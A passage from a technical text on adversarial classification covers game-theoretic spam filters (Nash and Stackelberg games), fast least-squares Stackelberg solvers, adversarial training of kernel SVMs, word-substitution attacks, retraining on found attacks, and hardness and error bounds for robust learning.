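sender's cost = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(−w·x′ᵢ) + (ρ_A/2n) Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The learner chooses w and the sender chooses every x′ᵢ. The sender always wants a low score, and ρ_A sets the penalty for changing a message. The two players want opposite things on spam, but their loss terms are identical on legitimate mail, where y = −1, because both want the message delivered.

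An equilibrium is a useful guide only if there is exactly one. If there are two, the learner may prepare for one while the sender plays the other, and the resulting costs can be arbitrarily high for both. Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the losses are convex and smooth, the penalties are strongly convex, and the players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets. For the costs above, two further conditions make it unique:

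- The two losses have the same second derivative at every score.
- The product ρ_L ρ_A is greater than 1.

The second condition limits how strongly the players react to each other. When the adversary is penalised only lightly for altering messages, a small change in the weights causes a large change in the messages, which may cause another change in the weights. A larger ρ_L damps this cycle. If ρ_A is 0.1, for instance, the guarantee requires ρ_L to be above 10, which may be more regularisation than a designer wants.

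The 2009 paper had claimed uniqueness under different conditions, but Kanzow found that the proof relied on a false assumption, that the sum of two matrices always has a certain stability property if each matrix has it. In experiments with the new conditions, repeated runs from random starting points reached the same equilibrium, even when the product fell short of the bound by a factor of four. When it fell further short, some runs failed to converge or reached different equilibria.

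### A smoother hinge loss

The ordinary hinge loss has a corner at a margin of 1, so it has no second derivative there. Rounding off the corner would not be enough. On spam, the learner's loss would then bend near a score of 1 and the sender's near −1, which breaks the equal-curvature condition. The "Nash SVM" instead uses a loss that bends around zero. For a margin m and a smoothing width s,

- ℓ(m) = −m if m is below −s;
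- ℓ(m) = (s − m)/2 − (s/π) cos(πm/2s) if m is between −s and s;
- ℓ(m) = 0 if m is above s.

Its curvature is the same at m and −m, so both players can use it.

Brückner and colleagues give two ways to find the equilibrium. The first computes each player's best reply to the other's current move, then moves both players part of the way towards those replies. It chooses the step to reduce the total amount by which the players could lower their costs by switching, which is zero at the equilibrium. The second takes a trial step down the slope of each player's own cost, then uses the slopes at the trial point to make the real step. Each of its steps takes much less computation, but it often needs several thousand of them, while the first method usually needs only a few.

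Both methods keep the altered messages as variables in the optimization problem. In the experiments, each of the 400 training emails had 400 coordinates, so the solver had to find 160,000 altered coordinates as well as 400 weights. Training took up to 150 times as long as it did for the corresponding ordinary classifier.

### The spammer moves second

Spammers can often test a filter before they send anything. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds after seeing it. The learner leads:

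minimise over w:  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ w·x′ᵢ) + (ρ_L/2)‖w‖²

where each x′ᵢ minimises  a(w·x′) + (ρ_A/2)‖x′ − xᵢ‖²

Here a is the sender's loss, which rises with the score. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem is a constraint in another. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, even when all their objectives and constraints are linear. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models that change the data they are used on, describes Stackelberg games as a special case of that wider problem.

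If a is convex and smooth, and the sender can move a message anywhere in the feature space, the sender's best reply is the single point where the slope of its cost is zero:

a′(w·x′)w + ρ_A(x′ − x) = 0

Rearranging gives

x′ = x + τw, with τ = −a′(w·x + τ‖w‖²)/ρ_A

The sender moves the message in the direction opposite the weight vector w, and τ measures how far. Finding the move therefore takes one equation in one unknown instead of a search over d features. The learner's solver includes this equation as a constraint for each of the n messages and solves for w and all the τᵢ together, which involves d + n unknowns instead of about nd.

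The problem that results from this substitution is generally not convex, so a standard solver may stop at a local optimum. The sender must also be free to choose fractional or negative word counts, because otherwise the simple equation would no longer describe the best reply.

The loss a(z) = z has a slope of 1 everywhere, so τ is −1/ρ_A and every score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ_A. An adversary confined to a ball of radius r lowers the score by r‖w‖, so this sender behaves like one whose radius, ‖w‖/ρ_A, grows with the weights. Lower scores on spam raise the learner's loss and leave the problem convex, but lower scores on legitimate mail reduce the learner's loss, which can destroy convexity, as explained in the opening section. With the hinge loss, the learner's penalty on the weights keeps the problem convex if ρ_L ρ_A is at least twice the share of legitimate mail. When half the mail is legitimate,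 that threshold is 1, the same as in the Nash game.

Brückner and Scheffer point out that the linear loss leads to an existing method, the SVM with uneven margins, which requires a larger margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

### Stopping short of the limit

A single feature is enough to show the effect of the movement cost. As in the one-feature example in "Attack ranges and attack targets", spam is at 4, legitimate mail is at 0 and the boundary is at 2. The score here is 0.5x − 1. If the feature can range from 0 to 4, a worst-case adversary moves the spam to 0.

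The table shows how far two cost-conscious senders move the same message. One has the linear loss and the other the logistic loss log(1 + eᶻ), which flattens out once the score z is well below zero.

| Price ρ_A | Move, linear loss | New score | Move, logistic loss | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 4 (the limit) | −1 | 2.31 | −0.15 |
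| 0.05 | 4 (the limit) | −1 | 3.36 | −0.68 |

With the cost parameter at 0.1, the linear sender would move the message by 5 if the limit didn't stop it. The logistic sender stops at 1.69, a little past the boundary, because further changes would cost more than they gain. A learner who assumes the worst case cannot separate the two classes here, but one who knows the logistic sender's costs still has a gap between them to use, although the sender would respond to any new weights by changing its message again.

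### Tests on email

Both research teams used the same four collections of email, which range from about 75,000 to 170,000 messages. For each collection, they trained each method 20 times on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part, then tested it on the later messages, split chronologically into 20 periods. Each comparison therefore covers 80 periods. They scored each filter by its F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that were spam. A method won a period if its score was significantly higher than its rival's.

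The worst-case method used for comparison was the SVM of Teo and colleagues. It was trained against rescaled word counts in 2011 and against the deletion of up to 25 words in 2012.

| Test | Method | Wins and losses against an ordinary SVM | Wins and losses against the worst-case SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Worst-case SVM, rescaling | 64–2 | – |
| 2011 | Stackelberg, linear loss | 54–6 | 23–20 |
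| 2011 | Stackelberg, logistic loss | 69–6 | 30–18 |
| 2011 | Nash logistic regression | 72–0 | 40–6 |
| 2012 | Worst-case SVM, deletion | 20–30 | – |
| 2012 | Nash logistic regression | 57–8 | 57–5 |
| 2012 | Nash SVM | 65–2 | 57–3 |

These tests used real mail from later years rather than simulated attacks, which makes them more convincing than most in this field. The game-based filters clearly beat the ordinary SVM, but their advantage over worst-case training is less certain. The worst-case SVM easily beat the ordinary one in 2011 but lost to it more often than not in 2012, so much of the 57–3 result may come from a poor choice of its alterations or settings. On one collection, the Nash SVM's simulated sender added about 18 words to each spam message and removed about 24, whereas the deletion adversary could not add any.

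A comparison within the 2011 test better isolates the effect of the sender's motives. Brückner and Scheffer also trained a version of their game in which the sender's loss was exactly the opposite of the learner's. Both versions measured alterations by the same distance, but the one with the logistic loss won 48–9. The order of moves seemed to matter little, since the logistic Stackelberg filter beat Nash logistic regression in 16 periods and lost to it in 14.

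The advantage over ordinary classifiers shrank as the training set grew. It was also small on the one collection that covered only a few months, probably because its mail had little time to change.

Brückner and colleagues also simulated a sender who plays the equilibrium strategy. On mail from an email provider, this attack reduced the ordinary SVM's F-measure from 0.955 to 0.928, while the Nash SVM scored 0.939 with or without it. On the other three collections, the Nash SVM outscored the ordinary SVM by between 0.004 and 0.015 under attack. These gains are modest, given that the filter was designed for this attack.

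### Knowing the adversary's costs

The designer of a prediction game has to know what spammers want and how heavily each change to a message counts against them, as well as what they can do, which is all a worst-case filter requires. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_A, the weight on the sender's penalty for changes, from emails sent after the training messages but before the test messages. Varying ρ_A barely changed accuracy on those emails, although it clearly affected accuracy on the test messages. They concluded that ρ_A is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the period of the attack or other knowledge of the sender, and fixed it at 2 for the Nash SVM and 8 for Nash logistic regression. The learner's constant, ρ_L, was much easier to tune.

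The form of the cost is a guess too. Squared distance assigns the same cost to changing any word, however much the spammer needs it. It also assigns very low costs to small changes, so changing 100 features by 0.1 each costs the same as changing one feature by 1, although real spammers can only change whole words.

A worst-case guarantee holds whatever the sender's motives. Modelling the sender's costs adds realism, but a wrong guess about them can do harm, because an equilibrium protects the learner only if the sender behaves as the model predicts. Brückner and Scheffer warn that if the sender departs from the Nash equilibrium, both sides may do arbitrarily badly. The Stackelberg game does not need a unique equilibrium, but it still relies on the sender minimising the assumed cost.

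It also assumes that the sender sees the whole filter. Lowd and Meek call this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. But they also give efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it, so the assumption may be close to true for linear filters.

### Fast solvers for squared loss

If both players use squared loss, the Stackelberg game can be solved to a global optimum. Let the sender want message x to score z, and let it minimise (w·x′ − z)² + γ‖x′ − x‖². With α = ‖w‖²/γ, the score after the best alteration is

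w·x′ = (w·x + αz)/(1 + α)

The new score is a weighted average of the original score and the one the sender wants. In the running example, where ‖w‖² is 0.46, a spammer aiming for a score of −1 lowers it from 2.4 to 0.77 if γ is 0.5, and to −0.39 if γ is 0.1.

Substituting this formula removes the inner problem, but it leaves a ratio of quadratics in w that is not convex. Bishop and others (2020) found its global minimum by bisection, solving a semidefinite program to test each guess at the best loss. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, found that bisection needed about 30 of these programs and replaced them with one. They used a theorem that gives an exact convex test for whether one quadratic can be negative where another is zero. They then reduced the program to a second-order cone program (SOCP), and solving it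 was up to 20,000 times faster than bisection in their experiments.

The SOCP still requires an expensive decomposition of a matrix built from the data. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) avoids it by changing variables:

w̃ = 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1)

The altered score is linear in w̃ and α̃, and ‖w̃‖² + α̃² is always 1, so training is an ordinary least-squares problem restricted to a sphere. An iterative solver mostly just multiplies by the data matrix repeatedly, and the time to reach accuracy ε grows roughly as N/√ε, where N is the number of nonzero entries in the data. This suits email data, where most word counts are zero.

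Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) simplify the steps further in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*. Each round solves a linear system, rescales the result to length 1 and updates a correction term. The system's matrix never changes, so the solver factorises it only once. They report that the solver finds solutions about as good as those of earlier methods in less time, especially for sparse data with many features.

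They claim that their method is guaranteed to reach a global optimum, but their argument shows only that it approaches a stationary point. A stationary point on a sphere may not be optimal. For example, when minimizing the distance to a target outside the sphere, the farthest point is stationary as well as the nearest. A user can check afterwards whether a solution is globally optimal, using a known condition on the eigenvalues of one matrix.

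Squared loss is an awkward model of a spammer's aims, however. A sender with a target score of −1 would spend effort raising the score of a message that already had −3, although the filter would have delivered it anyway. The learner's squared loss has a similar fault, since it penalises spam that scores far above its target. An SVM's hinge loss does not penalise such messages, but using it means that the training problem no longer reduces to least squares on a sphere.

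## When the worst case cannot be found exactly

Against a linear classifier, the adversary can often find its best move with a formula or by sorting the features. These shortcuts fail when the boundary is curved, and can fail when the adversary swaps one word for another. Training must then use a bound on the worst case, or an attack that may not be the worst one.

### Attacks on a curved boundary

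A kernel SVM's score is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each support vector, plus an offset. With the Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), each support vector has most influence at its own position, and its influence fades with distance. Suppose there is one feature, γ is 0.5, and the score is

1 + 2k(x, 0) − k(x, −2) − 1.5k(x, 3)

The margins of a spam message at different positions are as follows.

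| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.42 | 0.27 | 1.61 | 2.85 | 2.00 | 0.36 | −0.48 |

A spammer whose message starts at 0 and can move by up to 3 should move it to 3, where it gets past the filter. But a search that always steps downhill goes left, because the margin at 0 slopes down in that direction. It stops near −2.3, where the margin is 0.19 and the filter still catches the message.

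For a linear classifier, 1 − margin is linear in the perturbation and therefore concave. A concave function cannot have two separate peaks, so a search that climbs to any peak has found the maximum. Here, 1 − margin has one peak on each side of the message, so it is not concave. The training problem is still convex in the weights, but the solver cannot reliably compute the loss it must minimise.

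### A ball in the kernel's feature space

Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, avoid this search with a method called adv-SVM. A kernel SVM is linear in the transformed input φ(x), so they let the adversary move φ(x) itself to any point within a ball. The ball has to be large enough to contain every alteration that the adversary could really make. Since the kernel gives inner products between transformed inputs, and k(x, x) is 1,

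‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² = 2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖²)

With γ = 0.5, a move of length 1 shifts the transformed input by √(2 − 2e^(−0.5)), or about 0.89. Shorter moves shift it less, so a ball of radius 0.89 covers all of them. Calling this radius r′, the dual-norm formula gives a lowest margin in the ball of y(w·φ(x) + b) − r′‖w‖, and training becomes

minimise over w and b:  ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b) + r′‖w‖)

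This problem is convex and has no inner maximum, but the ball contains many points that match no real input. Every transformed input has length 1, so real inputs all lie on a sphere. The adversary's best move in the ball is directly against w, which usually moves the input off the sphere. Even on the sphere, the inputs of a one-feature classifier form only a curve.

These extra points make the simulated adversary too strong. In the example above, ‖w‖ is about 2.58, and the two adversaries compare as follows.

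| Largest move of the message | True worst margin | Radius r′ | Worst margin in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.32 | −0.54 |
| 3 | −0.48 | 1.41 | −0.78 |

With a limit of 1, no real alteration causes any hinge loss, but training assigns the message a loss of 0.44. The radius cannot exceed √2, so raising the limit above 3 hardly changes the training problem. This approach is pessimistic, but it guarantees that no permitted alteration can change an example's classification if its margin is above r′‖w‖.

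### Training with random features

An ordinary kernel solver for 200,000 examples may need up to 40 billion kernel values. Wu and colleagues avoid computing them by using random features. The Gaussian kernel equals the average of

√2 cos(ω·x + β) × √2 cos(ω·x′ + β)

over random vectors ω from a normal distribution and random angles β. A single random pair gives a crude but unbiased estimate of the kernel. Each training step draws one example and one such pair, so its gradient is random in two ways, or "doubly stochastic". If the example has a worst-case hinge loss, a step of size η does the following:

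1. Multiply the coefficients of all earlier random features by 1 − η(1 + Cr′/‖w‖).
2. Give the new random feature the coefficient ηCy√2 cos(ω·x + β).

The simulated adversary adds very little computation because it appears only in the term Cr′/‖w‖, which makes old coefficients shrink faster. The solver saves memory by storing the seeds of its random number generator and regenerating the features as needed.

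Wu and colleagues prove that after t steps, the expected squared error of the score is roughly proportional to 1/t. The proof assumes that the length of w never drops below Cr′, although training starts from zero weights.

They tested the method on 200,000 images of the digits 0 and 4 from MNIST8M, an enlarged version of MNIST. Two of the four attacks follow the gradient of the loss, one in a single step and the other in ten smaller steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and ZOO needs only the classifier's outputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The running times are from the test without an attack.

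| Training | No attack | One step | Ten steps | Carlini–Wagner | ZOO | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel SVM | 99.48 | 98.82 | 97.82 | 89.42 | 91.90 | 50 minutes |
| Linear SVM, free-range | 98.39 | 97.61 | 98.81 | 87.26 | 88.39 | 41 hours |
| adv-SVM, constant steps | 99.46 | 99.45 | 99.20 | 95.46 | 95.32 | 57 minutes |

Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, adv-SVM cut the error from 10.6% to 4.5% with hardly any loss of accuracy on unaltered images. On the harder task of telling cars from trucks in CIFAR10, it was 51.8% accurate against the same attack and the ordinary SVM was 47.3% accurate, both close to guessing.

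The 41 hours for the linear SVM are due more to the choice of solver than to the model. Wu and colleagues trained it with CVX, a general-purpose package, and the free-range program of Zhou and colleagues has far more variables than it needs.

It is also somewhat unclear why adv-SVM did better. The version that Wu and colleagues first published subtracted r′‖w‖ from the loss instead of adding it, which models a perturbation that helps the classifier. That version still reported 95.00% against the Carlini–Wagner attack on digits, and the corrected one reported 95.46%. If the first experiments used the formula as printed, most of the improvement over the ordinary SVM came from something other than the simulated adversary.

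The theory limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, but attacks on images often limit the change to each pixel. If each of 784 pixels may change by 8/255, the attack strength in these tests, the whole change can have a Euclidean length of up to 0.88. A ball whose radius is based on a length of 8/255 would be far too small.

### Swapping one word for another

A spammer can replace "money" with "cash" and barely change the message. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, point out that the usual cost functions count this as two changes, one word removed and another added. They group interchangeable words into classes, which may also include misspellings such as "claerance" for "clearance". Their cost function adds nothing for a removed word if another member of its class replaces it. If each word has a weight of 1, the costs of changing a message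 that contains only "money" are as follows.

| Altered message contains | Usual cost | Cost with substitution |
|---|---|---|
| "money" | 0 | 0 |
| "cash" | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The possibility of attack affects how many words a spam filter should use. Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier, including linear and kernel SVMs, on Enron emails using different numbers of words, then simulated attacks on them. The best number of words under attack was generally larger than the number chosen by ordinary cross-validation. If a filter checks only the most informative words, a spammer can replace them with many synonyms that it does not check.

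A simple remedy is to replace each class of words with a single feature that records whether any of them is present. Swapping "money" for "cash" then changes nothing, and training needs no search. But the designer has to know the classes in advance, and the filter can no longer use differences between words in the same class.

### The integer program

Li and Vorobeychik also train a linear classifier directly against spammers who make substitutions. Each spammer looks for the smallest change that gets a message past the filter, and sends the original if that change exceeds a set limit. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) note in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* that finding this smallest change is NP-hard even for a linear classifier when each feature is present or absent. As in other Stackelberg games, the learner's problem may not be convex.

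They write the whole game as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Imagine a list of every message that a spammer could send. For spammer j and message a, let cₐⱼ be the cost, let zₐⱼ be 1 if the spammer chooses that message, and let rₐ be 1 if the filter lets it through. Each spammer chooses one message, and for every message a′ on the list

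Σₐ zₐⱼcₐⱼ ≤ cₐ′ⱼ + M(1 − rₐ′)

where M is a very large number. If the filter lets a′ through, the last term is zero, so the spammer's choice cannot cost more than a′. If the filter catches a′, the large M makes the constraint harmless.

The filter's loss depends on products of z and the weights, which are not linear. The program replaces each product zw by a new variable m with

- −Mz ≤ m ≤ Mz
- w − M(1 − z) ≤ m ≤ w + M(1 − z)

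When z is 0, the first line forces m to be 0, and when z is 1, the second forces m to equal w.

Just 30 features allow about a billion possible messages, too many for the solver to list. Li and Vorobeychik use constraint generation, which works much like the column generation of Teo and colleagues. In each round, an attack algorithm based on Lowd and Meek's finds new messages to add to the solver's list. To reduce the number of spammers, they also group the spam into 100 clusters and represent each cluster by its average.

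Even so, the method remains slow. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) say in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* that it can handle only 10 to 30 features.

### Retraining on the attacks found

Their alternative, called RAD, leaves the training algorithm unchanged:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. For each malicious example, search for the best attack on the current classifier.
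3. Add every new altered example to the training set with its malicious label, and train again.
4. Stop when the search finds nothing new.

If the search is exact, the final training loss is an upper bound on the classifier's loss under attack. When RAD stops, the best attack on each example is already in the training set, so the training loss includes the loss on that attack. The other altered copies can only increase the training loss.

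The bound may be loose because it counts every altered copy of a message, although the spammer can send only one. Ten copies with a loss of 0.3 each add 3 to the training loss. Column generation avoids this by counting only the worst copy, but it needs a special solver. RAD works with any training algorithm, and in the experiments of Li and colleagues it usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

On Enron emails with 30 features, RAD performed nearly as well as the integer program and ran much faster. Li and colleagues then trained SVMs, logistic regression and neural networks, with and without RAD, on 2,000 word features from Enron and the 784 pixels of MNIST. The ordinary classifiers did much worse when the adversary faced only a small penalty for alterations, while those trained with RAD kept nearly the same accuracy at every penalty level. On unaltered examples, RAD never did significantly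 worse than ordinary training.

Li and colleagues also used data from an experiment in which people rewrote ten spam and phishing emails to get them past an SVM. These people were much less effective than the automated search, so tests with automated attacks may overstate the danger from human attackers. Retraining on a model of their behaviour still made the SVM more robust to the emails that people had rewritten.

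### What a heuristic search can miss

For large problems, RAD needs an approximate search. Li and colleagues propose one that picks a feature at random, changes it in whatever way most improves the attacker's score, and repeats this with other features until there is little left to gain. This search can get stuck, as the downhill search did in the kernel example. In that example, RAD would add the altered message near −2.3 to the training set, with a loss of 0.81. The true worst loss is 1.48, so the training loss would no longer be an upper bound on the loss under attack.

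The usual remedy is to repeat the search from several random starting points. Li and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this version. Let B be the number of malicious examples and q the probability that all the restarts miss the best attack on an example. With probability at least 1 − p, the best achievable number of errors under attack, plus the regulariser, exceeds the training objective by at most

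Bq + ½[√(ln²p − 8Bq ln p) − ln p]

This allows about 19 extra errors when there are 1,000 spam messages, q = 0.01 and p = 0.05. Li and colleagues found that q fell quickly as they added restarts.

I would not rely heavily on this figure, because the training can change q. Retraining favours classifiers against which the search finds little. Some of these are robust, but others may simply be hard to search, and q could be much higher for them. The main experiments do not rule this out, because their simulated attackers used the same kind of search as the training.

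### Hardness beyond linear classifiers

A better search algorithm cannot solve the problem in general. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, study classifiers that predict the sign of a quadratic polynomial,

xᵀAx + b·x + c

An SVM with a polynomial kernel of degree 2 is a quadratic classifier. If an adversary may change each of the n features by up to δ, even checking whether it can fool a given quadratic classifier on a single input is NP-hard.

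This alone would not make training hard, because a learner might find a different classifier that is easier to check. Awasthi and colleagues therefore construct training sets that force any accurate quadratic classifier to resemble one whose robustness is hard to check. Their strongest theorem assumes that NP ≠ RP, which roughly means that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. Under this assumption, for every δ > 0 and every ε between 0 and 1/4, no polynomial-time algorithm can use a sample of size polynomial in n and 1/ε to distinguish these two cases:

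- Some quadratic classifier makes no errors under attack.
- Every quadratic classifier has an error rate above ε under attack.

So even if a perfectly robust quadratic classifier exists, no efficient algorithm can reliably find one with an error rate of, say, 20% under the same attack. Without an adversary, finding an accurate quadratic classifier is easy when a perfect one exists, because the polynomial is linear in its coefficients. Linear classifiers remain easy to train even against this adversary.

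The theorem concerns the hardest data distributions, so particular datasets may be easier, and it does not rule out finding a robust classifier of some other kind. The difficulty also depends on the shape of the perturbation set. If the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of on the change to each feature, the adversary minimises one quadratic subject to one quadratic constraint, which can be done efficiently.

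Awasthi and colleagues also show that training becomes feasible if the designer accepts protection against smaller changes. Their algorithm replaces each unknown change zᵢ with a vector uᵢ of length at most δ, and each product zᵢzⱼ with the inner product uᵢ·uⱼ. The resulting semidefinite program gives an upper bound on the damage. If damage up to that bound cannot change the classification, the input is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm turns the vectors back into numbers using random Gaussian values.

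On average, the resulting attack does at least as much damage as the best permitted one, but it may move some features beyond the permitted limit. The largest of n Gaussian values grows like √(log n), so the attack may exceed the limit by about that factor. The learner can therefore guarantee protection only up to δ/(C√(log n)), where C is a constant. For 784 pixels, √(log n) is about 2.6.

### Gradient steps in neural networks

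Adversarial training of neural networks has the same inner and outer problems as robust SVM training. There is no general formula for a network's worst case, so the standard method approximates it with projected gradient descent. This moves the input in several small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss, and returns it to the perturbation set whenever it leaves. Some faster versions take only one step. Like the other heuristic searches, projected gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the worst alteration.

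Awasthi and colleagues measured how much such a search can miss. They trained a small network on MNIST with this method, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3, and then selected 800 random test images on which the gradient attack had failed. An attack based on a semidefinite program succeeded on 244 of them (about 30%). It took about 200 seconds per image on a desktop computer, so one pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about 139 days. Gradient steps are much more practical for training, but a classifier that resists them may still be easy to fool.

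### Estimating the error under attack

A search and a relaxation together give a range for the true error. The lower estimate is the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong after the search alters them, because a better search might find more errors. The share that the relaxation cannot prove safe is an upper estimate, because the relaxation may include alterations that don't correspond to any real input.

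Both estimates also depend on the sample. If the classifier was chosen without looking at the m test examples, then by Hoeffding's inequality the measured share is too high by more than √(ln(1/p)/(2m)) with probability at most p, and too low by more than that with probability at most p. With 1,000 test emails and p = 0.05, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. If a search finds successful attacks on 5% of the emails and a relaxation fails to prove 12% safe, the true error under attack is between about 1% and 16% with at least 90% confidence.

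Using the training data instead requires a much larger allowance, because the learner chose the weights to do well on those examples. Awasthi and colleagues give a bound that adds 2√(2V ln m/m), where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. For linear classifiers, V is the number of features plus one, and the adversary does not increase it. For SpamBase, the added term is about 92 percentage points, so the bound is almost uninformative. A separate test set is far more informative if new mail comes from the same source and spammers make only the alterations in the model.
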